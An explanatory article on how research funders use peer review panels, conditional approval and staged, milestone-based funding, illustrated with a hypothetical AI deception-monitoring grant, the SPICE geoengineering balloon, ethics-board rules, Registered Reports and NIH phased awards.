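# Independent peer review and conditional, staged funding for AI safety research grants

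## What does a review panel decide, and what makes a grant conditional or staged?

A research grant is money that a funder gives a researcher or organisation for research, without expecting repayment or a finished product. The funder may be a government agency, a company, a foundation or a single donor. Proposals usually outnumber the grants on offer, and a funder's own employees seldom know every field well enough to choose between them, so many funders first ask outside experts to judge the proposals. This process is called peer review, and experts who meet to judge proposals together form a panel. Some funders also attach conditions to their approval, or pay for the first part of a project and decide later whether to fund the rest.

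AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, and includes work on making them act as intended. Governments, AI companies and philanthropists pay for it, sometimes together. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a pooled fund whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the philanthropic Schmidt Sciences. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of funders from an online grant platform, puts that fund at over £27 million and the 2025 giving of Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder, at $409 million, though many of its numbers are best guesses from public information. AI companies also employ their own safety researchers, whose work need not involve a grant or a review panel.

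### One grant, from call to final report

Suppose a university team wants £600,000 over three years to test whether one AI model can detect when another is deceiving its users. The rules of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of science and engineering, are a guide to how large public agencies would handle the proposal.

The funder first chooses a research subject. Its programme staff, who run the grant scheme and manage its awards, then publish a call for proposals. NSF gives applicants at least 90 days to respond. The research team writes a plan and a budget, and its university submits them.

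Programme staff check that the proposal follows the formal rules, and may return it without external review if it does not. NSF (2025) told its employees in a memo of 1 December that they would also be able to return a proposal that has every required part but describes the research in too little detail for a reviewer to judge.

If the proposal passes, programme staff look for outside reviewers. NSF used to require three reviews in most cases, but the December memo lowered the minimum to two. In the rare case where staff cannot get two from outsiders, an NSF employee with the right expertise may write one. Programme staff must also watch for conflicts of interest. For example, a reviewer who works at the applicants' university should withdraw from the decision (recusal).

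Each reviewer reads alone and writes a report. At UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's largest public research funder, a reviewer judges one application against published criteria and does not normally compare it with its rivals. Where the assessment method allows, applicants see the comments, without the reviewers' names, and may reply.

A review panel compares proposals, though its role can be narrow. At the UK's engineering research council, the panel uses the reviewers' reports to rank proposals by priority. It does not review the proposals again or study their costs in detail, according to UKRI's *Role of panel meetings in peer review*. Where a call has no separate review stage, UKRI's panel members read and score the applications themselves. Some proposals never reach a panel meeting. The Medical Research Council may shortlist proposals after outside review and reject the rest,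 according to UKRI's *What happens after you submit your proposal*. NSF's programme staff may now recommend an award without a panel discussion if the written reviews support it well enough.

From October 2026, UKRI is testing a first sift in which its own staff can reject applications, and it is making more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants to a call review one another's proposals. It also plans interviews for awards it considers higher-risk.

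At NSF, programme staff weigh the reviews and recommend an award or a refusal, and a division director generally approves the recommendation. The December memo also refers to a final sign-off by NSF's Chief Science Officer, meant to keep awards in line with a presidential order of August 2025. These approvals, and any budget discussions with programme staff, do not commit NSF to fund the team. Only a grants and agreements officer, in a separate division, can do that.

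Once the university accepts the award, it becomes the grantee, the party that receives the grant and is responsible for it. The 2020 policy statement of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, covers what follows, including the notice of award, payment, progress reports and audit. The grantee needs prior approval for some matters, including a change in the project's scope. If the grantee breaks the terms, NIH can suspend the grant, withhold support or end the grant. Otherwise, the grant closes with a final account of the money, a final report on the research and a statement of any inventions.

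### Advising, deciding and paying

A review panel's ranked list may be a decision or only advice. UKRI's *How AHRC panels work* describes the list from panels at the UK's arts and humanities council as a recommendation to the council. UKRI's general policy, as it stood in September 2025, deliberately separated assessment from the final decision, so UKRI employees with the right expertise could serve as assessors, but other employees had to decide. At Cancer Research UK, by contrast, the charity's funding committees or the relevant review board make the final decisions, according to its *How we make funding decisions*.

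A panel can also have the power to veto a grant but not to award one. Under the rules in NIH's *Peer Review Process*, a page from 2008, an application needed the support of both of NIH's review bodies before anyone could recommend it for funding, so either body could block a project even though neither could award funding itself.

A formally advisory panel is deciding in practice if programme staff approve its list unchanged every year. The US presidential order of August 2025 was aimed at this habit. According to *Trump Gives Political Appointees Final Say on Grants* (Zhang, 2025), under the order, US agencies may still take advice from peer reviewers but must not approve it as a formality, routinely defer to it or treat it as "de facto binding".

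A better way to judge a panel's power is to check whether the funder can pay for a project the panel ranked near the bottom, or pass over one at the top, and whether it must write down why. The inspector general of the US health department, HHS OIG, recommended that NIH keep central records of the awards it makes out of rank order and update its rules on justifying them.

Scoring a proposal is separate from deciding whether to fund it, even when the same people do both. The score reflects how good the panel thinks the proposal is, while the funding decision also depends on the budget. The average competitive UKRI grant in 2022–23 was £0.5 million, according to *UK Research and Innovation* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. At that size, a £5 million call could fund ten projects, so if the panel found fifteen excellent ones, five of them would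 go unfunded.

Funders differ in how they turn scores into funding decisions. According to *How we make decisions*, UKRI usually sorts applications into three tiers. The top tier has priority for funding, and the bottom tier is no longer considered. UKRI funds middle-tier applications with any remaining money, and may choose among them by strategic fit or at random. Where tiers are impractical, it funds applications in ranked order until the budget runs out.

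NSF leaves more to staff judgement. A full set of "excellent" scores is neither required for an award nor enough to guarantee one, because programme staff also consider the mix of projects, such as whether they try different approaches to the same question or build up a new field. NIH has moved in the same direction. At a May 2026 advisory council meeting, its institute for diabetes, digestive and kidney diseases described a funding strategy, in use since January, in which reviewers' scores remain central but staff balance them against other factors such as workforce needs (NIDDK, 2026).

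### The four possible decisions

When the reviewing is over, a funder can do one of four things with the team's proposal.

The panel can make an outright award, accepting the plan as it stands and committing the whole sum. For example, the funder might grant a team £600,000 for three years to carry out the study it proposed. The usual terms on reporting and spending still apply.

The funder can decline a proposal and invite the team to resubmit. For example, it might decline a proposal because the team plans to use only one AI model, and invite the team to apply again with several. The invitation doesn't commit the funder to anything, so the team could fix every fault and still lose to stronger competitors in the next round. NSF accepts a resubmission only if the team has substantially revised the proposal. NIH's *2.4.4 Disposition of Applications* allows a single resubmission, within 37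 months of the original due date and only if the call permits it.

Conditional approval is a decision to fund or permit a project once the applicants have made named changes and someone has checked them. For example, a funder might agree to grant a team £600,000 once it has added two more AI models to the design and a panel member has confirmed the change. The team then has to meet the listed requirements but no longer competes with other applicants. This works only if the requirements are clear and everyone knows who will check them. A researcher who had won conditional approval wrote on Dementia Researcher, a British site for people in that field, that the committee's feedback was "opaque yet procedural" and hard to interpret without earlier experience.

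In a December 2025 memo, NSF told programme staff to request changes before an award only when needed to support the award or to comply with law and policy. It also told them to drop local practices such as requiring applicants to respond to reviews.

Staged funding is a grant paid in parts, with each later part released only after a decision. *The funder pays £150,000 for a first year, and will release the other £450,000 only if the team's monitoring model catches at least eight in ten planted deceptions.* The decision point between two stages is a gate, where a project continues, changes or stops. The eight-in-ten target is a milestone, a result that the funder and grantee agree on in advance and check at the gate. If the monitor catches six in ten and the team can explain why, the funder might let the project continue with a revised design, which is a research plan changed after review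 or after the results of an earlier stage.

A grant is staged, in the sense used here, only if someone reviews the work before each instalment and is free to refuse further funding. If the second year's money arrives as soon as the grantee files a report, whatever the report contains, the grant is not staged. NSF commits the full sum of a standard grant at the outset and funds a continuing grant in increments. This distinction is largely about budgeting, and NSF tells staff to prefer standard grants so that it carries fewer commitments into future years. A continuing grant is therefore not necessarily staged.

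A funder can make a project's grant both conditional and staged by requiring design changes before the first stage and deciding after that stage whether to fund the next.

### Conditions before and after the money flows

Some conditions must be met before the grantee receives any funding. NIH tells successful applicants what further information or action it needs from them before it makes an award. For research on human subjects, this can include proof that an ethics board has approved the work. Changes required by a conditional approval must usually be made at this stage too. Other conditions apply while the project runs, such as reporting on progress, asking before changing the scope, or reaching a milestone.

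Before payment, the funder can easily withdraw, and the applicants have every reason to meet its conditions quickly. A year later, the team has hired people and perhaps turned down other work, so stopping the project does more harm, and programme staff may hesitate to do it. But by then there are results to judge. If a fault is visible in the plan, such as too few AI models in the test, the funder can insist that the team fix it before it pays. Nobody can tell from the proposal whether the monitoring method works at all, so the funder can act on that only at a gate during the project.

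### Five points of influence

A funder can shape research without overruling a review panel. It can influence the work at five points, and in an ordinary grant the panel has a say mainly at the third.

1. **Choosing the topic.** The funder decides which questions have money behind them before anyone writes a proposal. When the National Audit Office reported in 2025, the UK's science ministry made the main decisions on the shape of UKRI's portfolio, including how much each research council received. A rule in UK law called the Haldane principle left the choice of individual projects to an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, in practice by independent experts. The ministry could therefore favour a field without touching a single application in it.

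2. **Choosing the reviewers.** Whoever picks the judges can tilt the judgement, even with no wish to. Under NSF's *Chapter III*, an older edition of its rules on review, applicants may name people they consider well qualified and people they would rather avoid, but programme staff decide whether to use the suggestions. A sift by the funder's own staff also belongs here, since it settles which proposals outside experts ever see.

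3. **Making the award.** The funder may follow the panel's ranking, depart from it or ignore it. It can also attach conditions to its approval, and so change the research as well as select it.

4. **Deciding on continuation.** At a gate the funder can release the next part of the money, ask for a revised design or stop. It may have the power to stop between gates as well. The August 2025 order, as Zhang reported, requires US agencies to ensure that, with a few exceptions, they can end new grants "for convenience", which means without any fault on the grantee's part.

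5. **Controlling publication.** A grant agreement can give the funder a right to read a paper before it appears, to delay it or to forbid it. Terms can also push the other way: NIH's include policies on public access to papers and on sharing data. A funder with a right to forbid publication can leave the first four points entirely to others and still decide what the rest of the field learns.

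## How can a panel approve a project on condition that its design changes?

Suppose the panel reading the proposal for the £600,000 deception study likes the research question but finds a fault in the design. The team plans to write all the planted deceptions itself, so it may unintentionally write ones that its own monitor catches easily. The panel wants to fund the study, but only if the team fixes this fault.

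To approve the project conditionally, the panel first names the defect, which is that the people who build the monitor also write the test. It then states what would fix this, for example that people outside the team who have not seen the monitor must write at least half of the deceptions. It sets a deadline, perhaps 60 days, because the funder cannot give the reserved money to anyone else in the meantime. Finally, it says whether programme staff, the panel's chair or the full panel will check the revised design.

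Who should check that the design meets the condition depends on what the panel asked for. Programme staff can confirm that a plan gives half the writing to named outsiders. If the panel had asked for deceptions "of realistic difficulty", someone who knows the field would have to judge them. If the team said it could find no outsiders and proposed a different test, the panel would have to meet again, because it never approved that study.

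### The rules in ethics review

Ethics boards have faced the choice of whether to approve a project with conditions for decades, and they have formal rules for it. In the US, a board must approve most research on human subjects that the federal health department, HHS, conducts or supports. The department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) issued guidance in November 2010 on approving such research with conditions. The guidance is mostly advice, though it also restates binding regulations. It predates a 2018 revision of those regulations, but OHRP says it still reflects the office's general thinking.

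Before it approves a study, a board must find, among other things, that the design minimises the risks to participants, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and that participants will give informed consent. Under OHRP's test, the board may approve a study with conditions, without having to meet again, if it can already make all of these findings on the assumption that the researchers will meet the conditions. Otherwise, it must reject the study or put it off to a later meeting.

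OHRP illustrates the difference with a study in which aspirin might make participants bleed. A board could put its concern to the researchers in either of two ways:

- *Clarify whether you will exclude people who have taken aspirin in the past 14 days.*
- *Add "a history of aspirin use in the past 14 days" to the exclusion criteria.*

With the first wording, the board generally cannot approve the study yet. If it did, the researchers might answer that they will include aspirin users, and the board would have approved a risk it had never weighed. With the second wording, the board knows which study it is approving, and an office employee can check that the researchers have added the words.

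The HHS guidance also allows a board to set conditions without dictating the exact text. It can ask researchers to confirm something it has assumed, supply a missing document, or make a substantial change within clearly stated limits. But whoever checks the response needs more expertise when the board specifies less. If the board lists the exact contrast agents and doses that a study may use in its X-ray procedures, an administrator can compare the revised plan with the list. If it only asks the researchers to describe the type and amount, OHRP's example calls for a radiologist to decide whether their answer is medically appropriate.

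The checker can therefore be anyone with the right expertise, including the chair, another member, an outside consultant or a member of staff. Some changes are too large for one person to check, such as a new hypothesis with a new design to match, a justification for giving patients a placebo when a treatment exists, or a description, missing from the proposal, of what will happen to the control group. The board needs this information before it can judge the risks, so a study reviewed at a full meeting has to go back to a full meeting.

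Researchers sometimes propose additional changes while meeting the conditions. Spelling corrections need no review. The chair or an experienced member can approve a minor change, but anything larger goes back to the full board. Without this rule, a team could win approval for one study and then turn it into another while the board was checking the conditions.

The approval takes effect on the date the checker accepts the changes, and the researchers may do nothing involving human subjects before then. If the checker and the researchers cannot agree, OHRP recommends consulting the chair or referring the matter to the full board. The board must also keep the correspondence and record every condition, along with the date the checker found that the researchers had met them all.

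A board can also approve part of a study. In one of the HHS examples, researchers want to enrol people aged 12 to 65, including pregnant women, but say too little about how they will protect the children and the pregnant women. The board lets them begin with other adults and asks for more information about the other two groups. It may do this only if the approved part would be scientifically valid on its own, since the board might never approve the rest.

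These rules protect research participants, and an ethics board does not have to choose between competing proposals, but the same logic applies to grants. A grant panel can ask whether it would fund the study that meets its conditions, at the price and rank it has in mind. If the panel cannot answer because it doesn't know what that study would look like, it should invite a resubmission.

### Conditional ethics clearance in the EU

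The EU attaches ethics conditions to grants. Under European Commission guidance for Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, every shortlisted proposal goes through an ethics review, separate from the review of its scientific merit, before anyone signs the grant agreement. Only proposals with serious or complex ethical problems go on to an in-depth assessment by a panel of outside ethics experts, according to *Ethics Appraisal Process*, a guide from the European biobank network BBMRI-ERIC. The experts can clear the proposal, clear it with conditions or refuse clearance.

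A team with conditional clearance receives a report that lists the requirements. According to the University of Leeds' *Ethics for grant preparation*, the team must respond to them in writing before it signs the grant agreement. It can meet some of them later, because they fall due during the project. The requirements become part of the agreement, and the funder can enforce them through the checks, reviews and audits described in the European Research Council's *Ethics guidance*.

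Under OHRP's rules, the full board reviews every study above a certain level of risk, and a single reviewer then checks the simple changes it requested. The EU sorts proposals first and sends only the difficult ones to its expert panel. It also lets a project start with some conditions still open, which saves time but leaves the funder to deal with any failure to meet them after the team has hired its staff.

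Horizon Europe uses conditions more sparingly than its predecessor, Horizon 2020. In the earlier programme, ethical issues in a proposal led to formal requirements in the contract. Reviewers now impose a requirement only if an issue is serious or complex, and otherwise just flag it. According to slides by FFG (2023), Austria's research promotion agency, about 57% of eligible proposals raised some ethical issue, but only about 10% of signed projects had conditional clearance. Nearly all the others had full clearance. The two percentages have different bases, since most eligible proposals never become signed projects.

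FFG also warns that clearance does not free a team from ethical obligations. The applicants' ethics statements become part of the project description, so they bind the team even where reviewers set no condition. A grant panel could similarly ask the deception team to write outside testers into its plan before the award. If the team agrees, the funder can hold it to its proposal without setting a separate condition.

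### The SPICE balloon

A British project on geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate, is the best-documented case of a research funder holding back one experiment until its design and purpose had passed an extra review. In 2010, the UK's engineering and environment research councils (EPSRC and NERC) called for research on geoengineering. Researchers from several fields developed proposals at a five-day workshop, and the councils funded two of them. One was Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), led by Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, which examined whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight.

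Most of SPICE took place in laboratories and on computers, but the team also planned one field test, in which they would pump water through a one-kilometre hose held up by a balloon. Engineers wanted to see how the balloon and hose moved in the wind, and whether their computer models had predicted this movement, because a real system would need a hose about 20 kilometres long. The test would have released about 150 litres of water, roughly two bathfuls.

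Peer reviewers recommended that EPSRC hold back the money for the balloon while the rest of the project went ahead (Parkhill and Pidgeon, 2011, *Public Engagement on Geoengineering Research*). Watson would assemble evidence, and a panel would assess it and advise the two councils on whether to release the money. This arrangement resembled the partial approval in the US guidance, since the laboratory work had value whether or not the balloon flew.

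The panel consisted of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and a member of a civil society organisation. It met in June 2011. Richard Owen, a professor at the University of Exeter, had developed the criteria at the councils' request, according to the University of Exeter's *Responsible Innovation*, an account of his work's influence. Macnaghten (2023), in *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body*, lists the five criteria with the panel's finding on each:

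| Criterion | Finding |
|---|---|
| The test is safe, and the team has identified and managed the main risks, which are acceptable | Passed |
| The test complies with the relevant regulations | Passed |
| The team has a clear account of the project's nature and purpose for outsiders | Passed pending |
| The team has described possible future uses and their effects, and has a way to review these as new information emerges | Passed pending |
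| The team has identified ways to learn what the public and interested groups think of those uses and effects | Passed pending |

The balloon had therefore met the two criteria that a safety review would normally cover, and it had already passed a university ethics review. The three criteria still open concerned the experiment's purpose and who had been able to comment on it.

The councils had also arranged for researchers from the other geoengineering project to consult the public. Parkhill and Pidgeon ran workshops in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham with 32 people recruited without any mention of geoengineering. In a preliminary report published in August, they found that people who disliked the idea of putting particles in the stratosphere did not necessarily oppose the balloon test. But questions about the balloon often turned into worries about using the technology at full scale.

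At the end of September, the councils postponed the test. The next day, Watson wrote in a blog post, *Testbed delay* (The Reluctant Geoengineer, 2011), that the panel had recommended the delay to allow more discussion with interested groups and that the SPICE team supported it. He expected these groups to include environmental organisations, but early talks with them had been difficult. They wanted to talk but could not appear to endorse geoengineering while campaigning for cuts in carbon emissions.

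This was a weakness in the conditions. The deception team can hire outside writers if it has the money, but Watson could not make an environmental group take part in a discussion. The criteria also did not define how much consultation would be enough. Macnaghten's slides may omit more detailed requests from the panel, but as worded there, the last three criteria are closer to the first aspirin sentence than to the second.

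#### Why the team cancelled the test

The team called off the test in spring 2012, and its members gave somewhat different reasons. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012), Watson first cited the lack of an international agreement governing such experiments. He personally felt that even a harmless demonstration was premature, though many colleagues disagreed.

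Watson also pointed to a patent application covering the delivery technology. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* reported that Peter Davidson, a consultant, had filed it with two Cambridge engineers, Hugh Hunt and Chris Burgoyne, before anyone proposed SPICE. Hunt was also a member of the SPICE team. Nobody accused the inventors of wrongdoing, but Watson said that the full team heard the details only a year into the project and that many members, including him, were uncomfortable. None of the panel's five criteria covered who might profit from the technology.

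The remaining reason was time. Resolving these issues would require long discussions, and the test lost value each month because its results were meant to inform the rest of the project. Watson said any further delay would in practice be a cancellation. Hunt told the Science Media Centre that EPSRC had still not given permission and that "we've decided we've had enough of waiting."

The panel never rejected the balloon, and the team cancelled it before the councils had made a final decision. The University of Exeter quotes a letter from an EPSRC manager who described the cancellation as partly a response to the reviews. But the university was making a case for the influence of its own research, and Watson's statement does not give the panel's findings as a separate reason. Still, his concerns about governance overlap with the panel's, and Hunt's complaint shows that the lack of approval mattered.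 A deadline would have helped here only if it had applied to the funder's decision rather than to the applicants.

The project lost fairly little by going without the balloon. John Shepherd, an ocean scientist who had chaired a Royal Society study of geoengineering, called it "an optional extra" to the more important work. The laboratory and computer studies continued, and the engineers tested kites instead.

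#### What the researchers around SPICE concluded

Phil Macnaghten and Owen reviewed the process in *Nature* while the test was still only postponed, and Watson quoted their main lessons in The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Good governance for geoengineering* (2011). The framework should have existed before the project, nobody should have announced a test date before the team had met the criteria, and the social research should have been set up and funded earlier. All three lessons concern timing, and the councils had approved a project that included the balloon before working out what criteria the balloon would have to meet.

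In *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013), Jack Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten used SPICE as the case study for a general framework. They concluded that responsible research has four dimensions: anticipating possible effects, reflecting on one's own assumptions, including other people in the discussion, and changing course in response to what they say. They argued that the framework could be useful well beyond the research councils they had designed it for.

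Two years later, *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* (Stilgoe, 2015) used SPICE to argue against a popular proposal for regulating geoengineering research, which would let experiments below some threshold of physical risk go ahead without special oversight. SPICE would have fallen below any such threshold, and it was still controversial. Interviews with people who had an interest in SPICE, reported in *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research*, support this point. Many were troubled by what the balloon was a step towards ("The purpose was the problem," one said), although the interviewees broadly agreed that it posed no direct environmental risk.

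Some scientists objected to the purpose for other reasons. David Keith, a leading geoengineering researcher, thought the test was pointless because it could only make the technology cheaper, and he considered the technology cheap already. Changing the hose or the balloon would not have resolved his objection. A panel can use conditions to fix a design, but if it doubts that anyone should run the experiment, asking for more work will only delay the applicants. It would do better to settle that doubt before the award, or to refuse funding.

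### Registered Reports

Scientific journals also have a form of conditional approval. Reviewers of an ordinary paper see the study only after it is finished, when they can no longer change its design. They may also favour papers whose results support the hypothesis, so that negative results go unpublished and research looks more successful than it was.

With a Registered Report, the authors submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect the data. Reviewers can ask for a larger sample, a better control or a different statistical test, and the authors revise the plan. If the editor is satisfied, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. The authors then do the research and submit the full paper. Reviewers check whether the authors followed the plan and whether the conclusions fit the data, but cannot reject the paper because the hypothesis failed.

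The format seems to make a large difference to what journals publish. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. The 96% could be a fair picture of psychology only if nearly every hypothesis were true and nearly every study were large enough to show it.

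A lower share of positive results does not by itself mean better research. In *Initial Evidence of Research Quality of Registered Reports Compared with the Standard Publishing Model*, Courtney Soderberg and colleagues (2021) assessed quality more directly by asking 353 researchers to rate 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparison papers on 19 measures. On average, the Registered Reports scored higher on every measure, with the widest gap in the rigour of the methods and analysis. The differences in novelty and creativity were small enough to be due to chance, so there was no sign that early review had made the studies less original.

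Both comparisons are weakened by the fact that authors chose the format themselves. Researchers who submit a plan for early review may already be more careful than their colleagues. They may also choose the format for questions with uncertain answers, where a promise to publish is most valuable to them. More than half of the Registered Reports in the study by Scheel and her colleagues repeated earlier experiments, often ones that people had reason to doubt. These replications cannot explain the whole gap, because only about half of the Registered Reports that were not replications had positive results. In the Soderberg study, raters could often have recognised a Registered Report from its text, and those who approved of the format may have scored it generously.

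These results are also hard to apply to grants because a Registered Report combines early criticism of the design with a guarantee of publication, and the two studies cannot separate the effect of one from the other. Much of the fall in positive results probably comes from the guarantee, because authors no longer have a reason to hide or rework a negative finding. A grant panel that demands a better design but doesn't guarantee publication would probably get only part of the benefit.

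Some funders and journals have set up joint schemes in which they coordinate their reviews of a single study plan, and a successful applicant receives both a grant from the funder and a promise of publication from the journal. The Children's Tumor Foundation, a US charity, did this with the journal *PLOS ONE*, and Cancer Research UK did it with *Nicotine & Tobacco Research*. A joint scheme lets applicants answer one set of criticisms before the budget is fixed. When the funder reviews the plan first, as is usual, the journal's reviewers might ask for twice as many participants after the budget is set.

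There is less evidence on joint schemes than on Registered Reports in general. Katie Drax and colleagues (2021) interviewed people involved in them for *A Qualitative Analysis of Stakeholder Experiences with Registered Reports Funding Partnerships*. Interviews can show where a scheme is slow or confusing, but to learn whether it produces better studies, a funder would have to randomly assign proposals to joint or separate review and compare the results.

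### Do the reviewers end up designing the study?

A panel that sets conditions does some of the applicants' design work, which has risks. Applicants usually know their equipment, data and staff better than the reviewers do, but they may accept a bad suggestion because they need the money. If many teams apply to the same panel, their studies may come to share its preferences and blind spots. A reviewer who has prescribed a design may also be slow to admit later that it was wrong.

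SPICE came close to this kind of shared work. The panel worked with the scientists to bring the project into line with the funders' idea of responsible innovation, according to *Time for a Government Advisory Committee on Geoengineering Research* in Issues in Science and Technology. The ethics rules create a similar pressure, since a condition is easiest to check when the board has written the exact words itself. A panel that wants clear conditions will be inclined to write more of the study.

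A panel can be exact about the result it needs and leave the method to the applicants. OHRP allows this when it lets a board ask for a substantial change within stated limits. In the deception study, people who have not seen the monitor must write at least half of the test. The team could hire them, exchange test material with another laboratory or use a collection that someone else has published. Programme staff could check any of these against the same written condition. The team should also be free to argue that the panel has misunderstood the design, and someone other than the reviewer who proposed the condition should consider that argument.

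The ethics rules also suggest a limit on conditional approval. OHRP does not normally let a board approve a study on condition that the researchers revise their hypothesis and redesign the study around it. The researchers have to redesign the study themselves first and then resubmit it. A grant panel that finds itself rewriting the research question can likewise decline the proposal and invite a new one.

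Applicants who disagree with a panel are still under pressure to give in, because the panel can withhold their money. The pressure is weaker if the panel sets only a few conditions, each addressing a fault that would otherwise have led it to refuse the grant. Reviewers can offer their other ideas as advice, which the team is free to ignore.

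## How is later funding tied to the results and the revised design of the first stage?

The deception team has £150,000 for its first year and will get the other £450,000 only if it passes the gate. Someone has to read the results, review the team's proposed changes to its plan, and decide whether to release the money.

Programme staff can judge the revised design themselves, which is usually quickest because they already know the project. An outside panel would take longer but have less reason to defend a project the staff have supported. Or the funder can make the team compete again, which is slow and leaves the team unsure of its future but lets the funder compare the project with everything else it could fund.

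### When programme staff decide

In what NIH calls phased awards, its staff decide whether a project moves on to the second phase. Two common types are the R61/R33 and the UG3/UH3, named after the codes for their first and second phases. The R61/R33 is an ordinary research grant, while the UG3/UH3 is a cooperative agreement, which means NIH staff help guide the research after the award.

Applicants to NIH's *Limited Competition*, a UG3/UH3 call for better methods of turning medical discoveries into treatments, submit one application for two phases. The first phase lasts one to three years and tests whether an idea is feasible. The second lasts two to four years and puts the idea into use at several institutions. The whole project can last at most five years, with up to $650,000 a year in direct costs. Each phase needs its own aims and budget, but reviewers give the two a single score, so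 a team cannot win funding for a good pilot if its plan for the second phase is vague.

The application must also include a milestone plan of up to three pages, and NIH will not review an application without one. The plan lists yearly milestones for both phases and a separate set that the team must meet to move from the first phase to the second. If NIH chooses to fund the proposal, its staff and the researchers negotiate the final list, which becomes part of the notice of award.

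Outside reviewers can influence the milestones before that negotiation. Under a 2009 procedure at NIAID, NIH's institute for allergy and infectious diseases, peer reviewers judged the milestones proposed for the R21/R33, an older phased award. A programme officer then negotiated changes that the reviewers or institute staff had recommended.

Near the end of the first phase, the grantee applies for the second. At NIH's institute for neurological disorders (NINDS), this application is usually due 60 days before the first-phase budget ends, according to the institute's *Phased and Transition Awards*. It does not go back to peer review. Staff check whether the team has met its milestones, often consult colleagues and senior managers, and may ask for more information.

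NIH's *UH3 Transition Application Guidance* (2017) gives the timetable for one such gate, in a programme on why patients do or do not follow their treatment. In January 2018, each team had 30 minutes to present its work and 15 minutes for discussion. NIH asked an outside scientific panel for feedback on the presentations, but the panel did not make the decision. Applications were due on 9 April, staff reviewed them until June, and NIH planned to decide in mid-July. Staff had five things to consider:

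- whether the team had met its milestones
- whether it was likely to complete the second phase
- how much it could contribute to the programme's research network
- whether its plans fitted the programme's priorities
- whether NIH had the money

Teams also had to justify any second-phase activity that differed from the original application. A staff gate is weakest here because the peer reviewers scored the second phase before anyone had results from the first. If those results lead to a substantially different study, the funder's employees may be the only people who judge the new design, and under a cooperative agreement some of their colleagues have been helping to run the project. NIAID's procedure partly addressed this by letting the institute recruit outside consultants to help decide whether a team had met its milestones. ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research, also relies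 on its staff to manage projects against milestones.

#### Why a team can meet every milestone and still lose the second phase

NIDDK's *Clinical research milestones*, a template for researchers planning clinical studies, includes the milestone "Enrollment of 25% of the target sample size", to which the researchers add a date. If a trial needs 400 patients, they might promise to enrol 100 by the middle of the second year. Support for later years depends on satisfactory progress against such milestones. If a team falls short, the institute may ask for a remedial plan or monitor the study more closely.

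NIAID's staff first determined whether a team had met its milestones, and only then assessed the project's priority and the money available. A team that enrols its 100 patients has shown that people will join the trial, but the question may matter less than it did two years earlier if another group has since answered it, and the funder may not have the money to continue. The *Limited Competition* call also states that an award for the first phase does not guarantee one for the second.

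A missed milestone gives the funder a reason to stop, but the funder is also free to stop when the grantee meets its milestones, so the grantee carries the risk. A funder that wanted to share the risk could set aside the second-stage money at the start and promise to release it if the team met its milestones. It would then have to keep that promise even if a better project came along. A public agency whose budget depends on a yearly vote may be unable to make such a promise.

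### How to write a milestone

Under NIH's definition in the *Limited Competition* call, a milestone needs a goal, a date or decision point, and evidence in numbers that the team has reached the goal. "Make good progress on the monitor" has only a goal, and a loose one. The deception team could write this instead:

*By the end of month ten, the monitor will flag at least 160 of 200 deceptions written by outsiders, and will wrongly flag no more than 10 of 200 honest answers.*

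The limit on false alarms is necessary because a monitor that flagged every answer would catch all 200 deceptions but be useless. Setting the date at month ten gives the funder two months to decide before the first year's money runs out.

Craig Hopp, an official at NIH's centre for complementary and integrative health, advises applicants to read their milestones as a reviewer would and ask whether they are rigorous and specific enough. In NIH's *Milestone Driven Awards*, he suggests asking which first-phase achievement would make the second phase "a safe bet". Many easy milestones don't meet that standard. NIDDK's template also lists regulatory approvals and staff training, which help the funder spot delays but are not evidence that a treatment works. A team could complete every administrative step on time and still not know whether its method works when the funder decides on the second phase.

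Applicants have a reason to propose milestones they are sure to meet. Reviewers can push for harder ones, but a team that needs 160 detections to keep its staff will then be tempted to tune the monitor to the test. The funder can reduce the temptation by keeping the 200 deceptions secret until the day of the test. It can also set a milestone that the team can meet even with a negative result, such as measuring the detection rate to within six percentage points, and let the people at the gate decide whether the measured rate justifies more money.

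Any sharp threshold also makes some decisions a matter of luck. Suppose the monitor would catch exactly 80% of deceptions over the long run. If it were tested on 200 of them, it would catch fewer than 160 nearly half the time by chance. A funder that stopped the project at 158 and continued it at 160 would be basing its decision on a difference that chance could easily produce.

### Green, amber and red in clinical trials

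Trial researchers, particularly in the UK, often sort results into three bands to deal with borderline cases. The method is common in trials with an internal pilot, the opening part of a full trial, when the researchers check whether they can recruit patients, keep them and deliver the treatment as planned. If the trial continues, the pilot's participants normally count towards the trial's final result.

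Before the pilot starts, the researchers and the funder agree on progression criteria, the figures they will use to decide whether to go on. The trial continues as planned if the result is in the green band and should normally stop if it is in the red band. If the result is in the amber band, the trial may continue if the researchers can find out what went wrong and change the protocol, the trial's detailed plan, in a way that is likely to fix it.

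Suppose a trial needs 420 patients and has 24 months to recruit them. Ten hospitals take part for the first six months and 20 for the remaining 18. If each hospital recruits one patient a month, the pilot will bring in 60 patients and the rest of the trial 360. The funder and the team agree on these bands:

| Band | Patients recruited in six months | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 60 or more | Continue as planned |
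| Amber | 36 to 59 | Continue if a revised design can reach 420 |
| Red | 35 or fewer | Stop, unless there is an exceptional reason |

The pilot recruits 42 patients, or 0.7 per hospital per month. At that rate, 20 hospitals would add only 252 more in 18 months, for a total of 294. A trial that small could easily miss a real benefit of the treatment. The result is amber, and the team has to work out how to recruit the other 378 patients.

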